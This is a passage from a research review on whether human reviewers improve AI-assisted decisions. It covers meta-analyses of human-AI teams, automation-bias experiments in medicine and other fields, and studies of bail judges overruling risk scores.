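| All experiments | 370 | +0.64 | +0.30* | −0.23 |
| AI better than person | 249 | +0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Person better than AI | 121 | +0.40 | +2.20 | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | +0.22* | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +1.07 | +0.19* |
| Yes-or-no answers | 132 | +0.56 | −0.17* | −0.53 |
| Numerical answers | 24 | +0.91 | −0.77 | −0.81 |

*Not significantly different from zero. Columns that should match within a row differ slightly because each comes from a separate statistical model.

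Adding a person to the AI gave an average gain of 0.30, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so the true average could be zero. Results were worse than full automation when the AI was better alone, but much better than full automation when the person was better alone. The pooled experiments suggest that if an insurer's system already outperforms its examiners, human review would make its decisions less accurate, unless the examiners have an advantage that most participants lacked, such as a document that the system doesn't receive.

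The kind of task also mattered. Vaccaro and colleagues call a task a decision if people choose among fixed options or give a number, and a creation task if the answer is open, such as a piece of writing. In decisions, a person and a machine together did worse than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, they may have done better. That gain was not statistically significant, but its difference from the loss in decisions was. Claims review consists of decisions. The losses were largest for numerical answers, which is discouraging for an insurer that wants examiners to correct the amounts its system proposes, although that estimate is based on only 24 effects.

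### Why relative ability matters so much

In one of the pooled papers, Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. At classifying birds, they were 81% accurate on their own and 90% accurate with the AI, better than either people or the AI alone.

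Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People's general reluctance to follow advice could produce much the same pattern, because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, and the reluctance that Bartlett and McCarley measured does the most harm when the AI is the better judge. The pooled data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The first is a reason to choose more skilled reviewers, and the second is a reason to get reviewers to defer more.

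Explaining the AI's answer or stating its confidence, as designers often do, made no significant difference. Dividing the work between people and the AI may help more, but only three experiments tested this. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI learned to predict when a person would classify an image better than it could, and referred those images to that person. This is a form of selective review, except that the person decided the referred cases instead of checking a recommendation. The combination was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another experiment, physical therapists corrected the features on which an AI based its assessments, and accuracy reached 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries written by an AI, and the edited summaries were slightly worse than those people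 wrote themselves.

### What follows from the average loss

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, a critique of human oversight, cite the headline result to argue that the phrase "human in the loop" gives a false impression of safety. They are right that adding a person does not guarantee better decisions. But the loss of 0.23 is measured against whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, and in 121 of the 370 effects that was the person. In those cases the alternative to the pair would be to switch off the AI, so the result does not support full automation.

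Wilson and colleagues also infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, because human-AI pairs did badly where the AI was stronger. They mistake a loss relative to the AI for a fall in performance. If an AI's accuracy rises from 73% to 90%, and the accuracy of people using it rises from 80% to 87%, their decisions have improved even though they now do worse than the AI alone. That weakens the case for keeping a reviewer, but it doesn't mean the better model led to poorer outcomes. In the pooled experiments, people gained more from an AI that was better than they were (+0.74) than from one that was worse (+0.40).

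The benchmark is also somewhat demanding because Vaccaro and colleagues identified the better party from the same experiment's results, where good luck could put either party ahead. Suppose a person and an AI would each be right 80% of the time in the long run, and chance moves their measured scores by about 3 points either way. The higher of the two scores will average 81.7%, so if the two together are also right 80% of the time, they will seem 1.7 points worse on average. This matters little when one party is far ahead. An organisation can also run a trial to find out which party is better, but it has to pay for the trial and repeat it when the system changes.

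Results varied so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts what will happen in any particular workplace. Among the 315 effects that measured accuracy in decision tasks, the person and AI together beat the better of the two alone in 44% and beat the AI alone in 52%. The task and the relative ability of the person and the AI explain some of the variation, but Vaccaro and colleagues could not explain much of the rest.

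Workload might account for some of it. Vaccaro and colleagues did not code the time allowed per case or the demands of other tasks, so we cannot tell from the averages what happens when an examiner's time falls from 9.6 minutes to 58 seconds. Most experiments scored overall accuracy, which treats all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may still be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors, even when average accuracy falls.

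### Newer AI systems

The experiments, from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly predate the use of large language models at work. Many tested simple statistical models, and 65 of the 370 effects came from systems that the experimenters only pretended were AI. In papers from 2020, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.56. This loss had disappeared by 2022, which could have meant that researchers were learning to design better combinations.

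The evidence on newer systems does not support that. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. There was almost no overlap with the earlier set of studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53, from 1,955 effects in 420 papers) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced that loss to 0.20.

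Only 171 of the 1,955 effects, or 9%, included a measurement of the AI working alone. Without that measurement, it is impossible to tell from the other 91% whether the person added anything. The 171 may also be unrepresentative, since researchers probably measure the AI alone more often in tasks it can finish without help.

In this set, unlike the earlier one, people gained more when the AI's output came with an explanation. Studies that divided the work between person and AI had better results against both benchmarks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these as findings to test in future experiments, because they made many comparisons without correcting for the number, and because studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

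AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step. A second AI, from a different company, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked. The paper is a preprint, so its estimates need more independent checking than the 2024 ones. But both main results are in the same direction in the two analyses.

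### Crowd workers and professionals

Crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments, supplied 164 of the 370 effects in the 2024 analysis. They have less training than a claims examiner and less to lose from a mistake, so they may get less out of an AI than professionals do. Their average loss against the better party was 0.29, compared with 0.14 for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experts and non-experts had the same average loss, 0.23. In the 2026 analysis, crowd workers gained less from using AI, compared with working alone, than other participants did.

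These comparisons are weak evidence that expertise makes no difference, because experts and crowd workers did different tasks with different systems. A radiologist might be far better than a crowd worker at reading scans, but her AI might also be far better than the one that helps crowd workers spot fake reviews. If the result depends on how skilled people are relative to their AI, she could lose as much accuracy as crowd workers do by overruling a system that is better than she is.

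Reviews of individual studies don't settle the matter either. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found contradictory results on whether experts in a field show automation bias, even among systems that all offered one recommendation to accept or reject. It also found that too few studies tested a system on its intended users. Randomised trials that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice avoid some of these problems.

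### Reviews of medical decision support

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies of automation bias from several fields, with a focus on health care. In the studies that recorded clinicians' answers before and after they saw a system's advice, the clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. People who received wrong advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people who received no advice.

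The 26% is a relative increase. If doctors without advice would get 20 of 100 such cases wrong, doctors with wrong advice would get about 25 wrong. Full automation would get all 100 wrong, because these are the cases in which the system errs. When a clinician abandons a right answer for the system's wrong one, the patient gets the same decision as under full automation. Both figures therefore measure the harm of showing advice to someone who could have decided without it. Review does worse than full automation only when clinicians reject enough correct advice, and neither figure includes those cases.

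Lyell and Coiera (2017) examined 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found automation bias even in people who had a single task. The usual view had been that it arises only under the high workload of several tasks at once, as in Parasuraman's simulator. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis instead of monitoring, and checking the system's answer took a lot of mental work. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias depends on the total mental load of a decision, though few of the studies had tested it statistically against a control group. Lyell's later prescribing experiment also did not show the expected effect of complexity.

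If they are right, taking away the examiner's telephone would solve only part of the problem. She could still accept a wrong refusal if checking it meant comparing the policy, three medical letters and a year of payments.

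## Randomised experiments with reviewers given wrong AI advice

The pooled studies do not establish whether professionals resist bad advice better than crowd workers, because the two groups did different tasks with different systems. A more direct method is to insert known errors in an AI's advice and compare reviewers who see them with reviewers who don't.

The insurer could run such an experiment with 20 old claims whose right outcome it knows. It would write one right and one wrong recommendation for each claim, then toss a coin to decide which one each examiner sees. If examiners decide a claim wrongly more often when they see the wrong recommendation, the recommendation is the cause, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The insurer also knows how accurate full automation would have been, because it chose how many recommendations to make wrong.

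Many experiments compare reviewers given right advice with reviewers given wrong advice, but leave out a group that gets no advice. Suppose examiners decide 80% of claims correctly on their own, 90% with right advice and 65% with wrong advice. Right advice raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 15, but an experiment without the no-advice group would show only the combined 25-point gap.

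### Physicians trained to use AI

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial of automation bias among physicians who use ChatGPT. The same team reports the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan took part in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

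Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians had access to recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

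These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors can hardly have misled the rest, so the effect on those who did consult it was probably even larger.

The physicians nevertheless did much better than the flawed advice. If the altered recommendations all named a wrong diagnosis and the unaltered ones all named the right one, someone who copied ChatGPT would have been right in 50% of cases, compared with the physicians' 76%. If the physicians matched the other group's 90.5% accuracy on the unaltered cases, they were right in about 62% of the altered ones.

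On the same assumptions, the physicians had a catch rate of 62% and a false override rate of 9.5%, a ratio of 6.5. Under the break-even condition, they would improve on ChatGPT only if it were wrong in more than about 13% of cases. This estimate is rough because the 9.5% includes physicians who never opened the advice, and physicians might treat a more reliable system differently. But it shows that a trial can find substantial automation bias in a setting where review beats full automation.

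### Whether any wrong information would do the same

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect. A physician who receives a mistaken laboratory report or a misleading referral letter will also make more wrong diagnoses, and nobody would call that automation bias. On this view, the trial showed that physicians use the information they receive, which is usually desirable.

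Another control arm would show whether physicians give advice extra weight because it comes from an AI. Physicians in this arm would receive the same recommendations, with the same errors, but would be told that an experienced colleague had written them. If their scores fell as much as those of the ChatGPT group, the harm would come from the wrong content. A smaller drop would mean that physicians do give AI advice extra weight. The trial also had no arm without advice, so it can't show how much of the 14-point gap was harm from wrong recommendations and how much was the benefit that the other group got from good ones.

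The objection matters less when a hospital is deciding whether to buy the system, since a wrong diagnosis harms patients whatever the reason for it, and more when it is choosing a remedy. Warnings about AI might help if physicians trust AI in particular too much, but if they would accept the same mistake from anyone, the hospital would do better to make claims easier to check. Fluent, confident prose may also make an AI's errors more persuasive than those of an ordinary alarm, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

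Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did compare advice from an AI with advice from a person, although in a very different task. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the wings and tail. The cadets saw ten aircraft, had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and could not always see every feature. After most answers, they received a recommendation, which the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

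Cadets and the young public responded about the same to advice from an AI as to advice from a human. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. For the young public the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The full public sample of 9,000 adults, however, responded significantly more to the AI. The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the source was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the survey described the source as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing tests. The young public responded almost the same way to both descriptions.

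These results partly support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, at least for people who have only seconds to judge a picture. They can't show whether the same is true for physicians reading several paragraphs of medical argument.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues mainly studied whether cadets show less automation bias than other people. In the easier trials, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These rates include trials with correct advice, which made up about half the total, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. In a model limited to trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

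Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference. But the comparison between cadets and the public was not randomised, and the groups differed in other ways. The public did the task in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used AI. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft. In practice rounds without time pressure, they were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice trials measure skill only roughly.

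Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, but many of these "rejections" may have come from participants who were already right and had nothing to change. The totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are about what one would expect if the analysis included every easier trial with AI advice, even when the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. The similar rates therefore may not show that the cadets were more sceptical of bad advice without rejecting more good advice.

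The trials do not show what time pressure does either, since Kahn and colleagues do not compare the 10-second limit with the 7-second one.

### Being told that the source is an AI

Other experiments suggest that people sometimes interfere too much with an AI. In a 2026 experiment in *PNAS Nexus*, graders intervened more when told that the source was an AI, whereas automation bias would lead them to intervene less. However, extra intervention improves the marks only if it corrects more errors than it adds.

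Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, compared full automation with letting people adjust an algorithm's output. The option to adjust made people more willing to use the algorithm, but their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate.

Whether the gain in uptake is worth the loss in accuracy depends on what people would do otherwise. Suppose an algorithm is right 90% of the time and doctors working alone are right 75% of the time. If 60% of doctors would use the algorithm without being able to adjust it, overall accuracy is 84%. If the option to adjust it raises uptake to 80% but lowers accuracy among its users to 87%, overall accuracy rises to 84.6%. An insurer that can require its examiners to use the algorithm gains no uptake by letting them adjust it, and only loses accuracy.

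### Experience and wrong suggestions

Experienced professionals have more evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how much this helps. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

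The last column of the table combines the two reported rates, on the assumption that they apply to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions for those 40 mammograms.

| Experience of radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
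| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Suggestions alone | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The very experienced radiologists caught wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still followed or otherwise mishandled more than half of them. Only the very experienced group did as well as full automation would have, even though the system was wrong 30% of the time. All three groups also departed from nearly a fifth of the right suggestions, and the less experienced radiologists made more errors this way than they avoided by catching wrong suggestions.

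The study compared the same radiologists' readings with right and wrong suggestions, and it included no readings without suggestions. Some of the gap therefore reflects the help radiologists got from right suggestions, as in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

### Physicians who could see the outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians stop following a bad AI system once they see its results. For each of 60 fictitious patients, 105 physicians recruited online chose whether to give a new drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered if treated and 20% if not.

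The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians still did better than they would have by following the labels. Treating only the patients labelled highly sensitive would have produced an average of 27 recoveries among the 60. The physicians' actual treatment rates would have produced about 34, and treating everyone would have produced 42. Compared with treating everyone, the physicians would have lost about eight recoveries, about five of them because they treated patients labelled less sensitive less often than the others.

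In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The physicians gave it to 78% of patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating for both was zero.

For patients labelled highly sensitive, the physicians gave nearly the same rating to a valuable drug (69.5) as to a useless one (67.6). In both experiments 70% of treated patients recovered, so the physicians may have judged the drug by that figure without comparing it with recoveries among untreated patients. They also had few untreated patients to compare. In the first experiment, the average physician withheld the drug from only about three of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive.

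Following the AI therefore reduced the evidence that could have shown it was wrong. The same could happen to a claims examiner who accepts nearly every refusal the system recommends, because she would rarely pay one of those claims and learn that it was genuine.

The physicians' failure to notice that the labels were wrong is somewhat easier to excuse than their belief in the useless drug. In the first experiment, an average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the recovery rates she observed would differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time, even if the true rates were identical. She knew nothing about the patients beyond their labels, and nobody had told her whether the AI was experimental. Doctors normally have good reason to assume that a classification system has passed some tests. Physicians who rated the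 AI as more reliable, or had more positive attitudes to AI in general, did not respond to the labels significantly more than the others.

Neither experiment had a group that saw no labels or a group that saw labels from a human expert. An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, who were not explicitly told that the classification was AI-based. People may therefore rely too much on any official-looking label. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu make a similar point about wrong diagnostic advice.

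### Pathologists under time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of time pressure on professionals. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

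The researchers used a working AI and did not plant any errors. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Its mistakes were more realistic than invented ones, but the researchers had less control over them.

The percentage matters because a genetic test needs a sample with enough tumour DNA. Rosbach and colleagues used 25% as the threshold and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been correct without the AI switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI's estimate. This is within the range of 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues reported for medical decision support. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong without the AI switched to the correct side, again in agreement with the AI's estimate.

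By this measure, the experts lost slightly more right answers than they gained when they switched to the AI's side. Yet their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results are possible because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still cross to the wrong side of the threshold. If the truth is 27%, changing an estimate from 40% to 24% reduces the error from 13 points to 3 but turns a right answer into a wrong one.

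The 7% rate is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Experts must have given in more often than that when they had initially been right and the AI was wrong.

Time pressure did not make such reversals more common. They occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. But the resulting estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Similarly, if an insurer's examiners decided how much to pay, a heavier workload might make their errors larger without making them more frequent.

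The difference in size is uncertain because it rests on only 19 reversals in each condition and the errors varied widely. Rosbach and colleagues report no significance test for it, and a gap this large could easily arise by chance. There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when time was short. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a statistically significant difference. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which would help them when it was wrong but hurt them when it was right.

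A larger weakness is that no group repeated the task without the AI. An expert's estimates of the same image can vary. A pathologist who estimated 30% in the first round might estimate 22% two weeks later without any help, and if the AI had suggested 20%, her change would be counted as automation bias. A control group that made both estimates alone would show how many of the 38 reversals were ordinary variation. It would also show whether experts improve with practice, which is unclear because everyone used the AI in the second round.

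The countdown also differed from the time pressure in a busy laboratory. As Rosbach and colleagues point out, pathologists usually feel rushed because they have many specimens to assess, not because each one is timed. They also normally make this estimate with a brief look, so the ten-second limit may have taken away little of the time they needed. An examiner who needs to open three letters is hindered more when her time is cut to 58 seconds. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that time pressure does not change how often automation bias occurs in other work.

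### When correcting an error takes effort

Workload also depends on what a reviewer has to do after she finds an error. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it requires a new calculation, the form gives her an incentive to accept it.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value presented as extracted by an AI but chosen by the researchers, and decided whether the value was right. Half of the participants also had to enter the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong.

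People who had to enter a correct value marked fewer values as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, so accuracy was similar, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison but disappeared when the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the participants.

In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised people's criterion for overriding the AI without clearly changing their ability to recognise errors. Paperwork will probably stop reviewers from correcting some mistakes, as Sterz and colleagues feared about reports on overrides, but it may also prevent some harmful overrides. If the system is usually right, the benefit of preventing those could outweigh the harm from the errors that slip through. The insurer should still not use paperwork to improve decisions, because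 it burdens examiners who have found a real error as much as those who are mistaken.

Accuracy was measured on the last seven tables, where four of the suggested values were wrong. Accepting every suggestion would have been right 43% of the time, and even untrained reviewers did much better than that. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each of those tables, slightly less than the overloaded examiner has for a claim.

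The kind of error mattered far more than the requirement to correct it. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the reporting rules to recognise. On one table, the suggested value was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Reviewers can find a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but comparison doesn't help them find errors that depend on a rule they don't understand.

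The other manipulations had little effect. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small or because people were already trying. Making the AI's first three values all correct or all wrong did not noticeably change how people treated the next seven. Three tables may be too few to build the trust that Dratsch and colleagues tried to create with ten correct mammogram ratings.

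Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Their advantage was partly due to the test's design, because four of the seven AI suggestions were wrong and rejecting too many therefore did little to reduce accuracy. If only one suggestion in a hundred were wrong, the same habit could make sceptics the worse reviewers. Beck and colleagues did not assign attitudes at random, so people who dislike AI may also differ in other ways that affect their work.

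### Planted errors and errors at work

In every experiment with planted errors, the errors were common. Qazi and colleagues altered half of the recommendations in the group given flawed advice, Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their main set wrong, and Kahn and colleagues gave wrong advice about half the time. At a realistic error rate of 1%, each participant would have to review 100 cases to see one error on average, and few busy physicians would agree to do that.

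The catch rates from these experiments may therefore not apply to a more reliable system. A physician who has noticed two bad recommendations in her first four cases has reason to examine the fifth. The insurer's examiner may see a hundred good recommendations before a bad one, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that she would then overrule fewer recommendations, both good and bad.

Putting a lower error rate into the same formula can't correct for this. Suppose a system's mammogram ratings are right 95% of the time, and very experienced radiologists treat them as they did in Dratsch's study. They would turn 50 errors per 1,000 ratings into about 195, mostly by changing correct ratings. Radiologists who knew how accurate the system was might reject far fewer of them, but a study with a 30% error rate can't show how many.

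The researchers also decide how difficult the errors are to find. Beck and colleagues' reviewers would have looked highly competent if the only planted errors had been swapped digits, but human review would have looked almost useless if all of them had been violations of the reporting rules. A hospital or insurer that runs its own test needs a sample of errors its system actually makes, including the plausible ones that are hardest to find.

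Finally, the sessions were short. Qazi's physicians worked for 75 minutes, and most of Beck's participants finished ten tables in about ten minutes. No participant had used the same system every working day for a year, and no mistake could harm a real patient or claimant.

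## Outcomes in courts, welfare offices, hiring and cancer screening

Studies of working systems, unlike experiments with planted errors, cover thousands of real decisions by people who make them every day. They are limited because nobody knows how the cases would have turned out if people had decided differently.

### The unseen outcome

When a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because each decision determines which outcome gets recorded. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and an insurer that pays a claim without investigating it rarely learns whether it was fraudulent.

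Comparing a judge with full automation is hard because court records show what released defendants did, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge and a risk score would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants but disagree about 20. The judge releases ten whom the score would detain and detains ten whom it would release. Of these 20, the records show outcomes only for the ten she released. A researcher might assume that the ten she detained would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores. But if she detained them because they had threatened witnesses, they were probably more dangerous than their scores implied, and the assumption would make the score look better than it is.

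### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime before the case ended. For each defendant, they received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to detain or release. The 16% of defendants with the highest score for new crime were recommended for detention. The judges overruled 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. They generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

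The court's rota assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so every judge on a given shift faced a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone whose score was below a certain level, so their cases show how such defendants behave when almost none are in jail. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different maximum scores to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released everyone up to each score.

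They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, for example, they compared her results with the results of releasing the 85% whom the algorithm scored lowest. This way, a judge doesn't count as less accurate merely for being more lenient than the algorithm.

On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although the second figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. If the court had released everyone, about 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or been rearrested, compared with 15.9% of those the judges actually released. The released group was,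 if anything, slightly riskier than defendants as a whole, even though detention is supposed to remove the riskiest people.

Other goals, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates, do not seem to explain why some judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only arrests for violent crime, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. Concern for racial fairness does not explain these judges' poor results either, because the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial disparities.

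For most of these judges, the study supports Green's view that people oversee algorithms badly, but about 10% did better than the algorithm. Individual estimates are too noisy to identify with confidence which judges these are. The differences between judges don't look like luck, though, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

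### What the better judges seemed to know

Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with the rest of the 62. The weaker group's decisions led to 3.5 points more misconduct than the algorithm's, and the stronger group's led to 1.5 points less. Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar ages, charges and criminal records. Years of experience made no significant difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

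Angelova and colleagues then built a statistical model of each group's decisions, using only the information available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that information the algorithm didn't use improved the stronger judges' decisions and worsened the weaker judges' decisions.

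Every judge received a report that described the charges in detail and noted whether the defendant was homeless or had a telephone. In about 10% of cases, a court officer had also listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim or witness. The weaker judges were less willing than the stronger ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

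In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting money bail, and less to demographic facts such as race. Consistent with these answers, they required money bail less often and ordered drug and alcohol conditions or supervision more often. But treatment and supervision can change how a defendant behaves, so some of these judges' success may have come from preventing misconduct rather than predicting it. An algorithm that can only recommend release or detention cannot set such conditions.

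The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the extra detentions had no detectable effect on the misconduct rate of those released.

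Public pressure doesn't seem to help judges use the algorithm better. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

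A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used randomisation to deal with the unseen outcome. The county calculates a Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation that the judge either release the defendant on a signature or require cash bail, which the defendant must pay to go free. In a random half of first hearings, the judge saw the scores and the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 1,891 cases.

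This example uses invented numbers to illustrate their method. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 defendants. Without the score, judges release 750 on a signature, of whom 150 commit a crime and 600 don't. With the score, they release 740, of whom 130 commit a crime and 610 don't. The researchers can count directly that judges with the score made 20 fewer mistaken releases and released ten more harmless people. Because defendants were assigned at random, each half should contain about the same number of harmless people, so about ten fewer of them face cash bail in the half with the score. The score has therefore prevented about 30 errors, although nobody knows what any particular person on cash bail would have done if released on a signature.

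In the real trial, the score made no significant difference to the judges' error rate. Judges' decisions matched its recommendation in about 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 75% when they had.

No defendant had bail set by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results that full automation could have had. If the score recommended cash bail but the judge released the defendant on a signature, the records show how the defendant behaved. This information is missing only where the score recommended release and the judge required cash bail. That happened in 9% of cases where the judge did not see the score and 7% where the judge did, so the range of possible results was narrow enough to be useful.

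The score alone did worse than the judges, whether or not the judges saw it. Following it would have meant cash bail for many more people who would have caused no trouble. Llama 3, a language model that was given the same facts as the score, was also harsher and less accurate than the judges.

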